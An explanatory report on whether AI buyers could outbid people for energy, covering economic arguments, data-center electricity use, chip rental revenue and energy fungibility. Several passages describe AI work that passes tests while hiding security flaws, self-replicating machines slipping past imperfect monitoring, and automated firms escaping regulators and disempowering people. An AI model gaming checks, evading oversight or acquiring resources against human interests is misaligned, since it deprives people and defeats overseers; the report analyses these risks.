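# Could AI outbid people for energy? The market argument and the evidence

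## What is the argument, and who has made it?

The companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) draw on the same power plants and fuels as homes, farms and factories. Some economists and AI safety researchers (people who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm) worry that this could harm ordinary people even if nobody breaks a law or intends to hurt them. If running AI earns enough from each unit of energy, whoever pays for that energy could keep offering more than households can afford. People would then lose access to energy, and to the food and goods that take energy to make, through ordinary buying and selling.

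The economics writer Noah Smith put the worry most plainly in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a blog post he republished in 2026 with clarifications. He spends most of the post arguing that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every task better. But he makes an exception for competition over energy, which is scarce and which people and AI both need. AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food. In the 2026 introduction he put this exception first, writing that the real economic danger of AI is that it will take the land and energy people need, more than that it will take their jobs.

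Noah Smith compares the danger to what happened to horses. Horses could pull things as well after the motor car arrived as before it, yet their numbers collapsed. The city land and human time they required had become worth more in other uses, even though calories were getting cheaper. Smith acknowledges that the comparison is limited because horses, unlike people, could not buy their own food, own land or vote, and he expects most governments to step in before people starve. He also doubts that energy will be what limits AI, because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy. He therefore argues that mass deprivation could happen, but does not predict it.

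### The five conditions

This report uses "AI buyer" to mean whoever pays for the energy and materials that AI uses. That could be a company, an owner, a state or, in some scenarios, an AI system with its own money. AI buyers can price people out of energy only if five things are all true.

1. **AI buyers can pay more.** They would give more for the next unit of energy than ordinary households can. Economists call the most a buyer would give "willingness to pay", a slightly misleading term, because it depends on the buyer's money as well as the buyer's need. A freezing family with an empty bank account has a low willingness to pay for heat.
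2. **They need the same resources as people.** AI has to run on the energy, land or materials that people live on, or on things that suppliers can switch from one use to the other at little cost.
3. **Supply does not keep up.** New power plants, mines and farms come too slowly, or cost too much, to serve both.
4. **People's incomes do not keep up with prices.** Wages, dividends, pensions and benefits, taken together, rise by less than the cost of necessities.
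5. **No rule reserves enough for people.** No law, tax, ration or public utility guarantees households what they need to live.

A made-up town shows why the conclusion depends on all five. The town gets 100 units of energy a day. Its households have $1,000 a day to spend on energy and need at least 50 units to get by. While they are the only customers, the price is $10 a unit and they use all 100 units. Then an AI buyer offers $25 a unit for as much energy as it can get. The price rises to $25, so the households' $1,000 buys only 40 units, 10 fewer than they need.

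The households could still get the energy they need if any one of these conditions changed. If the AI buyer would pay no more than $15 a unit, the households' 50 units would cost $750. If its computers ran on something that households do not use, the price would not change. If new plants could deliver any amount at $12 a unit, the minimum would cost $600. If the households owned shares in the AI company and their energy budget rose to $1,500, they could pay the $25 price. And if the town reserved the first 50 units for homes at the old price, the AI buyer could bid any amount for the rest without reducing the households' supply.

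Each condition is a matter of degree and may hold sooner in some places than in others. The five conditions are also connected. The profits that let an AI buyer pay more are also somebody's income, and if enough of them reach ordinary people through shareholdings, taxes and benefits, the first condition can strengthen while the fourth weakens. Much therefore depends on who the AI buyer is and where its money goes, and the main statements of the argument differ on this.

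### Other statements of the argument

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, made a version of the argument some years before Noah Smith. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, set up a thought experiment. Superintelligence, meaning AI that beats people at virtually everything, arrives and does what its makers intended. It arrives, however, in an economy where governments do little except support markets. Firms in this economy survive by growing, and they grow out of the earnings they retain. He writes the retained earnings of all firms together as

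RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

Here F is the value of what firms produce from natural resources R, labor L and capital K, which includes intelligent machines; w is wages, i is the dividends and interest firms pay to households, δ is the wear on equipment, and g is net taxes. Nearly everything households live on comes from terms that are subtracted. A firm that shrinks those terms keeps more, grows faster and displaces its rivals. Competition therefore pushes wages down to bare survival, or to zero if machines replace workers altogether. It also pushes payments to investors toward zero, since firms without effective owners can undercut firms that have owners to pay. The remaining demand comes from firms buying from one another to grow.

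That is the fourth condition, derived from a theory of how firms compete. For the second condition, Pueyo argues that advanced enough technology would turn most shortages into a shortage of energy, because with enough energy people could recover scattered minerals or manufacture substitutes for scarce biological goods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that in an extremely rich economy even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that the growth might happen mostly in the virtual sphere while environmental limits and competing uses kept food scarce. If food prices rose a thousandfold along with the economy and a family's income rose a hundredfold, the family could buy a tenth of the food it bought before.

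The thought experiment's weak point is the fifth condition, which Pueyo assumes by leaving out nearly all political limits on markets. He gives reasons why governments would struggle to restore such limits, including competition between states and society's growing dependence on automated systems. But an imagined economy that starts without protective rules gives little idea of how likely real ones are to disappear. He is also less certain than many AI writers that people would lose their work, because machines built from increasingly scarce minerals could end up requiring more energy than human workers for simple jobs.

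The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a different story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, software first assists managers, then replaces them. Automated companies close deals faster with each other than with slower human-run firms, and before long those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply each other without outside help. Critch calls this network the "production web". For a long time people benefit from very cheap goods, and the replaced workers get generous retirement packages. Meanwhile, regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies deplete or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. Critch tells the story several times, changing which jobs are automated first and whether banks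 keep pace, to argue that competition produces the same outcome whoever takes each step. He names the blogger Scott Alexander as a forerunner, who in 2016 coined the phrase "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that run without people.

The production web is only a partial case of people being outbid. People lose in it because firms use up resources that no one owns or protects, such as oxygen, and this is closer to pollution than to a bidding war. No household loses an auction, since consumer prices start out very low and nobody sells the oxygen.

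*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger closer to Noah Smith's. Markets have served people tolerably well so far, it argues, because people do much of the work and much of the buying, so firms have to please them. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and workers receive around 60% of that output as pay. If AI takes over the work, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what people want.

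Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under "relative disempowerment", people may stay comfortable or even get richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. Under "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This second outcome could come about through a bidding war, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and the prices of these basics rise even as total output grows. If AI also gets more value out of each unit, there is more pressure to move resources away from human uses.

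Kulveit and colleagues describe another route that requires no shortage. Once people make up a small enough part of total spending, suppliers may stop maintaining the supply chains that only people use. One can imagine a maker of tractor parts closing because it has too few farmers left to sell to, even though steel and power are plentiful. Abundant energy might therefore not settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how far prices would rise or how far people's share of spending would have to fall. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily leave people worse off in absolute terms, since a person with one percent of an enormous economy may eat very well if food stays cheap.

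### Owners, firms or AI systems as buyers

Noah Smith's version assumes that people own AI and collect its profits, so the contest for energy is between rich people and poorer people. This is an old problem with some old remedies, including taxation. Smith lists the possibility that AI might come to own itself as a separate worry.

In Pueyo's thought experiment, the buyers are firms that have owners in name only, and he expects senior managers and investors to fare no better than anyone else. Critch's buyers are also firms, and they still have boards, but the board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Kulveit and colleagues often describe the AI systems themselves as the competitors, and say that some might effectively own themselves.

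The further the buyer is from a human owner, the more easily the fourth condition is met, because less of the profit goes to people. But the scenario also becomes more speculative. Companies with billions to spend on electricity already exist, while an AI system that spends on its own account would first have to acquire property, and courts or custom would have to let it keep that property.

### Being outbid and being robbed

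Someone who is outbid keeps everything they already own. The seller chose to sell, the buyer paid, and no one's property rights were violated. A family that owns a farm, a well and solar panels keeps them, and even gains if prices rise. The people in danger are those who have to buy what they need out of wages, pensions or benefits. Seizure would harm the family too, because it would take what they own.

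Noah Smith can imagine a few AI owners with robot armies overthrowing governments while most people starve, but he treats that as unlikely and separate from the market scenario. The two can overlap, though. Either lobbyists or soldiers could remove a rule that reserves energy for households. If a market left millions hungry, the warehouses would probably need guards. The production web ends with facilities that Critch describes as "well-defended", and in one version governments find that they could shut it down only through civil war. By then, force or the threat of it partly determines who gets resources, as prices do in the other accounts.

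### How much electricity data centers use

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in one hour. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

Most AI computing happens in data centers, buildings full of computers that also handle video streaming, file storage and much else. A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. A large AI data center can draw more than 100 MW, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The largest one under construction could use as much as two million households.

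The most detailed count for the United States is the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Sarah Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center. They estimated how many servers are in operation, multiplied that number by the power each one draws, and added the power used for cooling. They found that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. For 2030 they project 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The ends of that range are stress tests that assume every uncertain input is off in the same direction. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, is based instead on lists of sites that are operating, under construction or announced, and gives a similar range of 9% to 17%.

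Neither figure measures AI alone. Sarah Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to make up nearly 40% of all servers in 2030, though each draws far more power than an ordinary server. Data centers also don't displace other electricity users in their projection. They did not model a shortage of grid power, and the national forecast they use for comparison implies that electricity use outside data centers will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. Data centers would account for about a third of total growth.

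Reports about new data centers often give the size of their grid connections in gigawatts, which is easy to mistake for consumption. Using 649 TWh in a year means drawing about 74 GW on average. Sarah Smith and colleagues calculate that supplying this would take 148 GW of connections, because data centers use only around half of the capacity they request.

The shares are smaller worldwide. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of world consumption given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, though the agency elsewhere gives 1.5%. It projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the total and slightly more than Japan uses today. In November 2026 the agency was still warning that demand could double by 2030,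 according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Energy consumption at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers. It rose even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, by the IEA's estimate, because more people are using AI and using it for more energy-intensive work. Generating a video or running an agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

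Electricity is only part of the energy people use, since most cars, furnaces and tractors burn fuel directly. The IEA looked at share prices and found that investors did not expect AI to benefit energy companies in general, because its demand is too small relative to the whole sector. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment were an exception. For AI buyers to price people out of food, AI would have to be many times larger than in any of the projections for 2030, though a much smaller AI industry could strain local grids where data centers cluster.

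## How could AI buyers outbid households, and where would their money come from?

When buyers want more of a good than is available, its price rises until some of them buy less or go without. Suppose a grid can supply 100 units of energy a day and its customers try to buy 120. Sellers can charge more and still sell everything. As the price rises, some customers turn down the heating, others close a workshop, and a few stop buying, until total demand falls to 100 units.

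The customers who drop out are those with the lowest willingness to pay, whether they lack the need or the money. A family that stops heating its swimming pool looks the same to the seller as one that stops heating the children's bedroom, because both have stopped buying at that price.

### How money divides a fixed supply

In the simplest case, supply stays at 100 units a day whatever the price. People spend $100 a day on energy, so the price is $1 a unit and they get all 100 units. AI buyers then start spending $900 a day. Total spending on the same 100 units is now $1,000 a day, so the price rises to $10 a unit and people's $100 buys 10 units.

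As long as each group spends a fixed sum, the general rule is

price = (household spending + AI spending) ÷ supply

Households' share of the energy then equals their share of the spending, here a tenth. They have as many dollars as before, but another buyer now has nine times as much to spend.

A household with b dollars to spend on energy and a minimum need of n units falls short once the price passes b/n. If two households each need half a unit a day and one can spend $2 a day on energy, it can meet its need until the price passes $4, a level that AI spending of only $300 a day would produce. If the other can spend $10, it can manage until the price passes $20, which would require $1,900 a day of AI spending. Poorer households therefore go short long before the average household does, so average consumption could look tolerable while some people were freezing.

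Real households would spend more on energy as its price rose, cutting back on clothes and outings to keep the heating on. If people in the example doubled their spending to $200, the price would rise to $11 and they would get about 18 units. Their energy would less than double because their extra spending also pushes up the price. AI buyers might also cut back as energy got more expensive, and new power plants would limit the price increase. Even before households spend more, energy sellers in the example take in $1,000 a day instead of $100, and that money is income for someone.

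### Why an economist could call this efficient

Economists call an outcome efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The outcome in the example is efficient because moving 40 units from the AI buyers to the households would help the households but hurt the AI buyers. The households couldn't buy those units from the AI buyers either, because they would have to offer more than $10 per unit and have already spent all their money.

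Noah Smith gave the extreme case in a March 2024 email exchange that the blogger Steve Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. If one person is born owning every resource in the world and everybody else starves, Smith pointed out, that outcome is also Pareto optimal, because feeding the others would leave the owner worse off.

Which outcome is efficient in this sense depends on who owned what at the start. If households had $550 of the $1,000 and AI buyers had $450, households would get 55 units, and that outcome would be just as efficient. Under a looser test, an outcome passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. An outcome in which AI buyers earn $30 from each unit would probably pass. But the test does not require the winners to pay any compensation, and it measures the losers' harm by their willingness to pay, so a poor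 family's cold house counts for little. One person may call the outcome efficient and another may call it a disaster without disagreeing about any of the facts.

### What a kilowatt-hour earns in AI use

The example assumed that AI buyers could pay a lot. Chip rental prices give some idea of how much they can actually pay. AI runs mostly on specialized chips called accelerators or GPUs, which companies rent out by the hour. On November 28, 2026, the going rate was $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 chip and $10.85 for its B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The much older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, although sellers advertised it at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

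Converting dollars per hour into dollars per kilowatt-hour requires knowing how much power each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects prices from company filings that allow an estimate. Anthropic and Google rent computing from SpaceX at about $5.27 and $11.46 per chip per hour, respectively, and the bank HSBC puts the same deals at $22 million to $50 million a year per megawatt. These figures agree if each chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts. At that power, a B200 brings in $4.76 per kilowatt-hour.

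US households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, and industrial customers paid 9.64 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The table compares AI revenue with the household price. The contract figures assume that a megawatt of computers runs at full power all year, using 8.76 million kilowatt-hours.

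| What the AI buyer or its landlord earns | Revenue per kWh | Multiple of the household price |
|---|---|---|
| B300 rental, $10.85 an hour | $5.43 | 30 |
| B200 rental, $9.52 an hour | $4.76 | 26 |
| Contracts of three to six months, about $40 million per megawatt-year | $4.57 | 25 |
| H100 rental, $2.74 an hour | $1.37 | 8 |
| Microsoft's five-year contract with the data center company IREN, $9.7 million per megawatt-year | $1.11 | 6 |

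The H100 figure is probably too low, since that chip uses less power than the newer ones. The Microsoft figure is somewhat high, because it counts only the power that reaches the computers. If we count all the power the site is built for, the contract earns about 70 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to four times the household price.

Most of this revenue has to pay for things other than electricity. How much an AI buyer could offer for power depends on whether it has already bought the chips. If it has, that money is spent whether or not the chips run, and switching them off saves only electricity and a few other running costs. The owner of an idle B200 would be better off running it with electricity at $3 per kilowatt-hour than leaving it off.

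A company that has not yet built its data center must expect to recover the whole investment, which leaves it far less to spend on power. Microsoft will pay IREN $48.3 million per megawatt over five years, and IREN puts the cost of the building and chips at $43 million to $45 million. The difference is 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which must cover power, staff and interest, so IREN could not outbid a household on those terms. Microsoft could afford to outbid one. HSBC estimates that the largest cloud companies earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year, and a company that earned this and paid IREN's price would have 83 to 95 cents per kilowatt-hour left before its other costs, around five times what households pay.

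### Why a higher electricity price barely deters AI buyers

Cape Fear Advisors estimated that building an AI data center costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt when spread over five years. Electricity for that megawatt costs about $840,000 a year at the average industrial price. Power is therefore about 7 to 9% of the combined cost, or perhaps 14% once cooling and other overheads are included. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of AI computing by about that percentage.

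A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would see its bill rise from $163 to $327 and would start switching things off. The AI company would more likely pass the increase on or absorb it. Even much larger increases in the whole price of renting chips might not put its customers off. If businesses get back five or ten times what they spend on AI tools, rents can rise a long way before they cut back, according to a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, carried by the brokerage Longport. Early 2026 fits this account. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compares renting chips at that time to trying to get a seat on the last flight out.

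However, today's revenue per kilowatt-hour overstates what AI buyers would pay for an additional one. An extra kilowatt-hour earns nothing without a chip to use it, so part of the $4.76 reflects the scarcity of chips, not energy. Companies also give their limited computing to the most profitable jobs first. With more chips and power, they would take on less profitable jobs, and rental rates would fall. Signs of this appeared by the end of November 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply.

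American homes bought 1,060 terawatt-hours of electricity in the first eight months of 2026, according to the EIA, an average of about 182 gigawatts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, so building enough to use as much power as those homes would cost around $9 trillion. AI buyers could hurt the poorest households with a fraction of that infrastructure, but even a tenth would cost about $900 billion, and its owners would have to find work for all the new machines at rents that covered the cost.

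The comparison also understates what households would pay if they had to, because 18 cents is only what they pay now. The first few kilowatt-hours of the day run the refrigerator and the furnace fan, and many families would pay several dollars for those if necessary. At $4.76 per kilowatt-hour, 100 kilowatt-hours a month would cost $476, which a comfortable family could afford but a poor one could not. AI buyers would therefore most easily outbid poor households for essentials and comfortable households for luxuries.

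### Who would the customers be?

One objection is that AI buyers could not impoverish the public without ruining themselves, because their revenue depends on what people can spend. On this view, people who could no longer afford heat and food could not afford AI services either, or the goods that other companies make with AI. AI companies would then earn less and bid less for energy, and the price would come back down.

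The objection is right that the money has to circulate, but it can circulate among a few people. In the example, AI buyers spend $900 a day on energy. If a small group of families owns all the power plants, they receive the $900 and can spend it on AI services, such as medical research, entertainment and the design of grander houses. The AI buyers then have $900 to spend on energy again the next day. The other households' $100 can circulate separately, as payment for work they do for the owners or for each other. The majority could stay at 10 units a day indefinitely, and every seller would still have customers.

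AI companies could also outbid many people without losing much business, because the poorest tenth of a population accounts for only a small share of its spending. If higher energy prices left those people unable to afford what they need, most AI companies' revenue would barely change. AI companies' need for customers therefore protects the middle class better than the poor.

States could also provide the money, since they can tax whoever has income and may want AI for defense or prestige, regardless of how much their citizens spend on it. Basu (2026), in *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI*, reported on a tour of Europe in which Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, promoted national AI projects with a multibillion-dollar plan to invest. Whether states could keep paying would depend largely on whom they taxed. A state that taxed workers to pay for data centers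 would soon lose revenue as the workers became poorer, while one that taxed AI profits would avoid this problem.

AI companies already buy a great deal from each other. Anthropic and Google rent computing from SpaceX, and Microsoft rents it from IREN. Cape Fear Advisors describe another deal, in which Nvidia rents computing from IREN for its own research. Nvidia signed that contract alongside an arrangement giving it rights to as many as 30 million IREN shares. In July 2026 Nvidia also had $36 billion of commitments backing AI cloud companies, so to some extent it supports the demand for its own chips.

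These deals among AI companies show how a closed loop might work, but they do not show that one exists. A company that rents computers to another AI company still relies on that company having income, which today comes from outside customers or from investors who expect outside customers later. If those customers disappeared, the deals would probably disappear too.

The most radical reply is that AI buyers might not need customers, because they could spend on growth itself. Newman asked Noah Smith to imagine a "planetary overlord" who cares only about increasing material wealth. The overlord would put every surplus into expanding AI, through more chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Each new machine would help to build the next. Feeding workers would look like a waste of land and electricity that could go into machines.

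Smith did not dispute the logic, but answered that the outcome depends on technology, because a limit on how many chips the world can make would leave energy for people. Both thought mass poverty was avoidable, and they ended up agreeing that it would follow only if AI could replace all human skills, there was no natural or artificial limit on AI, and the wealth was not shared.

This argument depends heavily on the overlord, an owner who reinvests everything forever. Most investors want growth because they, or someone they care about, will eventually consume something, so the overlord needs another motive, such as fear of a rival who is also reinvesting. Pueyo's thought experiment replaces motive with selection, in which firms that reinvest more of their earnings outgrow the rest, whatever anyone intended. Either process would take a long time to displace human spending, and in the meantime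 AI companies would still depend largely on ordinary customers. The objection is therefore strongest in the coming years and weakest in a distant economy where a few owners, or none, control most of the income.

### Three formal models

Economists have started to build mathematical models of economies in which AI does not serve people. Three of these models are relevant to whether AI buyers need human customers. People are not outbid for energy in any of the three, but each includes part of how that could happen.

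**An AI economy that trades with itself.** *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a group of human and AI traders who pass a fixed stock of money around. Each trader chooses what fraction of its money to spend on each of the others and on itself, and keeps those fractions forever. A dollar spent with a given seller always yields the same benefit. Traders try to maximize their average benefit in the very long run, which depends on how much money flows back to them.

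That aim makes them reluctant to buy from outsiders. Suppose a dollar spent at home gives you one unit of benefit, a dollar spent with your trading partner gives b units, and your partner spends everything with you. If you buy only at home, you end up holding all the money and get one unit of benefit per dollar in circulation. If you buy everything from your partner, each of you holds half the money at any time, so you get b/2 units per dollar in circulation. Buying from your partner is therefore worth it only if b is at least 2, meaning that a dollar spent on imports gives at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent at home.

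With two humans and two more capable AI traders, in every equilibrium the humans trade only with each other or themselves, and so do the AI traders. Every AI trader sells something better than any human does, so the AI traders never buy from people. Any money people spend on AI therefore never returns to them, and people who kept buying would end up with nothing.

This model answers the objection that AI needs human customers, since AI does well in it without human buyers. People keep their own economy and lose only the benefits of AI. This separation follows from the model's assumption of a fixed benefit per dollar. In an ordinary market, people who were short of money would cut their prices until even AI traders found something worth buying, and the two economies would no longer be separate. Whether people could live on what they earned at those prices is a question about wages. The model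 also leaves out energy. If it included energy and people owned some of it, AI traders would have a reason to pay them.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy with a fixed supply of electricity. Firms use machines and electricity to produce output, and the software in each machine determines how that output is divided. The first h units go into new machines, which carry copies of the same software, and the rest become goods for people. A machine that works as intended has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and then makes consumer goods. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine with h slightly above 1.

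If buyers can read the software perfectly, markets can deal with these errors. A machine that makes too many copies of itself sells for less, so firms give it less electricity, and that type dies out. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, the type that makes too many copies gets as much electricity as any other and multiplies faster. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

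The surprising result concerns the case in between, where buyers see a noisy measure of how many copies each machine made. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient economy is unstable however accurate the measure is, as long as it is not perfect. In the worst case for a greedy machine, buyers destroy all its copies whenever its reading falls outside the normal range. Its growth per generation is then

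h × (probability that its reading looks normal)

If a machine makes 1% too many copies and buyers catch it 0.5% of the time, its numbers still grow by about 0.5% each generation (1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005) and double in about 140 generations. Smaller errors are even safer for the machine because the chance of getting caught shrinks faster than the gain from the extra copies.

The result depends on that last step. Ely and Szentes assume that measurement errors tail off smoothly, so that readings near the edge of the normal range are very rare. If errors were spread evenly over a narrow range with a sharp cutoff, buyers could catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its growth factor would be about 0.96, so it would die out. Buyers in the model also judge machines one reading at a time. A manufacturer who kept records on thousands of related machines could average out most of the noise.

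In this model, people own the electricity, and firms can cut off any machine's power. In the bad outcome, the machines produce nothing that anyone wants, so the price of the electricity to run them is zero. Nobody is outbid for energy, but people with plenty of it have nothing to buy. The model describes how production for growth's sake could take over without an overlord who wanted it, by wrecking the market for consumer goods rather than by making energy expensive.

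**Work that nobody can check.** Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the cost of checking what AI does. More computing makes AI work cheaper, while checking it still takes human time. Companies therefore have a reason to use AI whose output they cannot verify, if they save more on wages than they expect to lose from mistakes. Some of that output meets every target and fails its real purpose, like software that passes its tests but hides a security flaw. It uses real resources all the same. The amount of such work is

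X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the total work AI does, s is the share people can verify, and τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI follows human intentions. If L is 100, people can verify 60% of it and τ is 0.9, the waste is 4. If they can verify only 30% and τ drops to 0.7, it is 21.

Catalini and colleagues then subtract X, human consumption and the wear on equipment from the economy's output. The remainder is available for new investment. The more that goes into bad AI work, the less people can consume or invest, even as measured output soars. If AI follows intentions perfectly, or people can check everything, X is zero and the problem goes away.

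The drain on human consumption comes from that subtraction. Catalini and colleagues assume that each unit of misdirected AI work uses up one unit of goods, and their model has no energy market to set the actual cost. They also assume that AI drifts further from human intentions as the gap grows between what it can do and what people can check. If checking kept up, through better tools or better-trained people, then under their equations AI could pay for its resources and greatly increase what people consume.

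They also leave open whether the drain is a loss. Their measure of society's welfare adds people's benefit from consumption to AI's own benefit from X, with AI's benefit multiplied by a weight λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 treats AI as a tool, so everything it diverts is waste. Setting λ to 1 treats AI as humanity's successor, and Catalini and colleagues accept that an economy where people consume nothing could then score well if AI benefited enough.

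## Can the same energy serve either a computer or a person?

In the made-up town, all energy came in identical units, so households could have used any unit the AI buyer took. Real energy comes in forms such as electricity, natural gas, diesel and bread, and computers run only on electricity. The second condition, that AI and people need the same resources, therefore depends on how fungible energy is, meaning how easily suppliers can switch it from one use to another without much loss or cost. Fungibility varies with the form of the energy, where and when it is available, and how reliably it arrives.

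### Electricity, gas and food

Electricity on a single grid is about as interchangeable as energy gets. A house and a data center on that grid draw on the same power plants, and when those plants are running at full capacity, more power for one means less for the other.

Natural gas comes close to being energy that can serve either a computer or a person. Americans used an average of 92 billion cubic feet of it a day in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. natural gas consumption set a monthly and yearly record in 2025* (2026). Power plants used 35.8 billion, industry 23.6 billion and homes 13.3 billion. About 45% of American homes heat mainly with gas, according to OK Energy Today's *EIA expects record U.S. natural gas consumption in 2025* (2025). An AI company that builds its own gas-fired plant to stay off the grid therefore still competes with households, but for heating fuel instead of electricity.

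Gas can also be used either to power computing or to produce food. Fertilizer factories use it as both a raw material and a fuel to make ammonia, the starting point for all nitrogen fertilizers, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*. Each summer, when electricity demand peaks, Egypt cuts fertilizer production so that gas can go to power plants, according to Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*. A data center on Egypt's grid would add to that demand. Power plants get this gas because of a policy, though, not because they outbid fertilizer makers. In the United States, St. James (2026), in *Data Centers Add Pressure to Gulf Gas Demand*, warned farmers that computing could increase competition for the gas that agriculture and rural utilities use.

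The link between fertilizer and food is weaker. IFPRI notes that average crop yields worldwide did not fall when fertilizer prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Soil holds some nutrients for years, farmers can switch to crops such as beans that need less fertilizer, and high crop prices that year helped them pay for fertilizer. Ammonia can also be made from coal, as most of China's supply is. But a steady global average can hide hardship in some regions, and fertilizer use in Africa fell by 25% in 2022.

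In 2026 war closed the Strait of Hormuz, and by April the price of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertilizer, had roughly doubled. The increase had reversed by June, according to Clarksen (2026) in *World Bank's 30% Fertilizer Price Forecast*. A short spike in gas prices is therefore unlikely to cause a food shortage by itself. A permanently higher gas price would be more dangerous, because stored nutrients would run out and every later crop would need fertilizer at the new price.

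Competition over oil is weaker still. Tractors, trucks and ships run on liquid fuel, which data centers burn mostly in backup generators. AI buyers also have no reason to buy food as fuel. A bushel of wheat holds about 107 kilowatt-hours of energy and sold for around $5 in 2025. A power plant that burned it would lose about two-thirds of that energy as heat, so the fuel alone would cost some 14 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, more than American factories pay for power from the grid. Making crops into motor fuel, by contrast, has sometimes been profitable. AI buyers compete with people over food mainly by bidding for things that farms need, such as gas, electricity and land.

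### Where and when the energy is available

Electricity goes only where there are wires to carry it. PJM, which operates the largest US grid, serves Washington, DC, and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Most of Texas has a separate grid with few connections to neighboring grids, so a data center in Dallas can strain the supply of a family in Houston but takes almost no electricity from a family in Philadelphia.

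Competition for fuel reaches farther than competition for electricity, because gas moves across the country by pipeline and, when chilled to a liquid, across oceans by ship. The data center in Dallas could therefore raise the price of gas in Philadelphia, or for a fertilizer factory in India, without taking electricity from either. In *Natural gas for power generation flat this summer* (2026), the EIA forecasts that American power plants will burn a record 46.1 billion cubic feet of gas a day in the summer of 2027, 6% more than in the summer of 2026. It attributes the record mainly to electricity demand from businesses and industry in two regions, including new data centers in Texas and Virginia.

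The answer also depends on the season. American gas use peaks in winter, when people heat their homes, and reached 126.6 billion cubic feet a day in January 2025. Power plants usually burn the most gas in summer, when people run air conditioners. Companies store gas underground from one season to the next, so gas burned to power a data center in July can leave less for furnaces in January. Electricity is much harder to store. Most batteries on the grid can run for only a few hours, so power that goes unused in April can't be saved for a January cold snap.

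Most data centers run day and night. Stopping them at three in the morning in April would make little difference to their neighbors, but on the coldest morning of the year they compete directly with electric heaters for power. A data center that could pause for those few hours would avoid much of that competition.

New solar panels can also free gas for heating. In 2025, homes used 11% more gas than the year before because the winter was colder. Power plants used about 3% less, even as data centers multiplied. The EIA attributes part of that drop to new solar panels and batteries, which replaced gas plants for many hours of the day.

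But the value of a kilowatt-hour depends on when it arrives and how reliable the supply is. Heating water or charging an electric car can usually wait for a sunny afternoon. A refrigerator can't go long without power, and the owner of an expensive AI chip loses rental income every hour it sits idle. AI buyers and households therefore compete hardest for reliable power, and a region could have plenty of energy over a year and still not have enough for both on a winter night.

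### How much energy does a person need?

An adult who eats a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 100 watts, about the same as an old-fashioned light bulb. In a rich country, the usual rule of thumb is that growing, processing, transporting, chilling and cooking that food takes around ten times as much, or 1,000 watts.

Food is a small part of the energy a rich country uses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses for all purposes in a year. That works out to about 9,000 watts per person. In Ethiopia the figure is roughly 500 watts, most of it from firewood and other plant matter.

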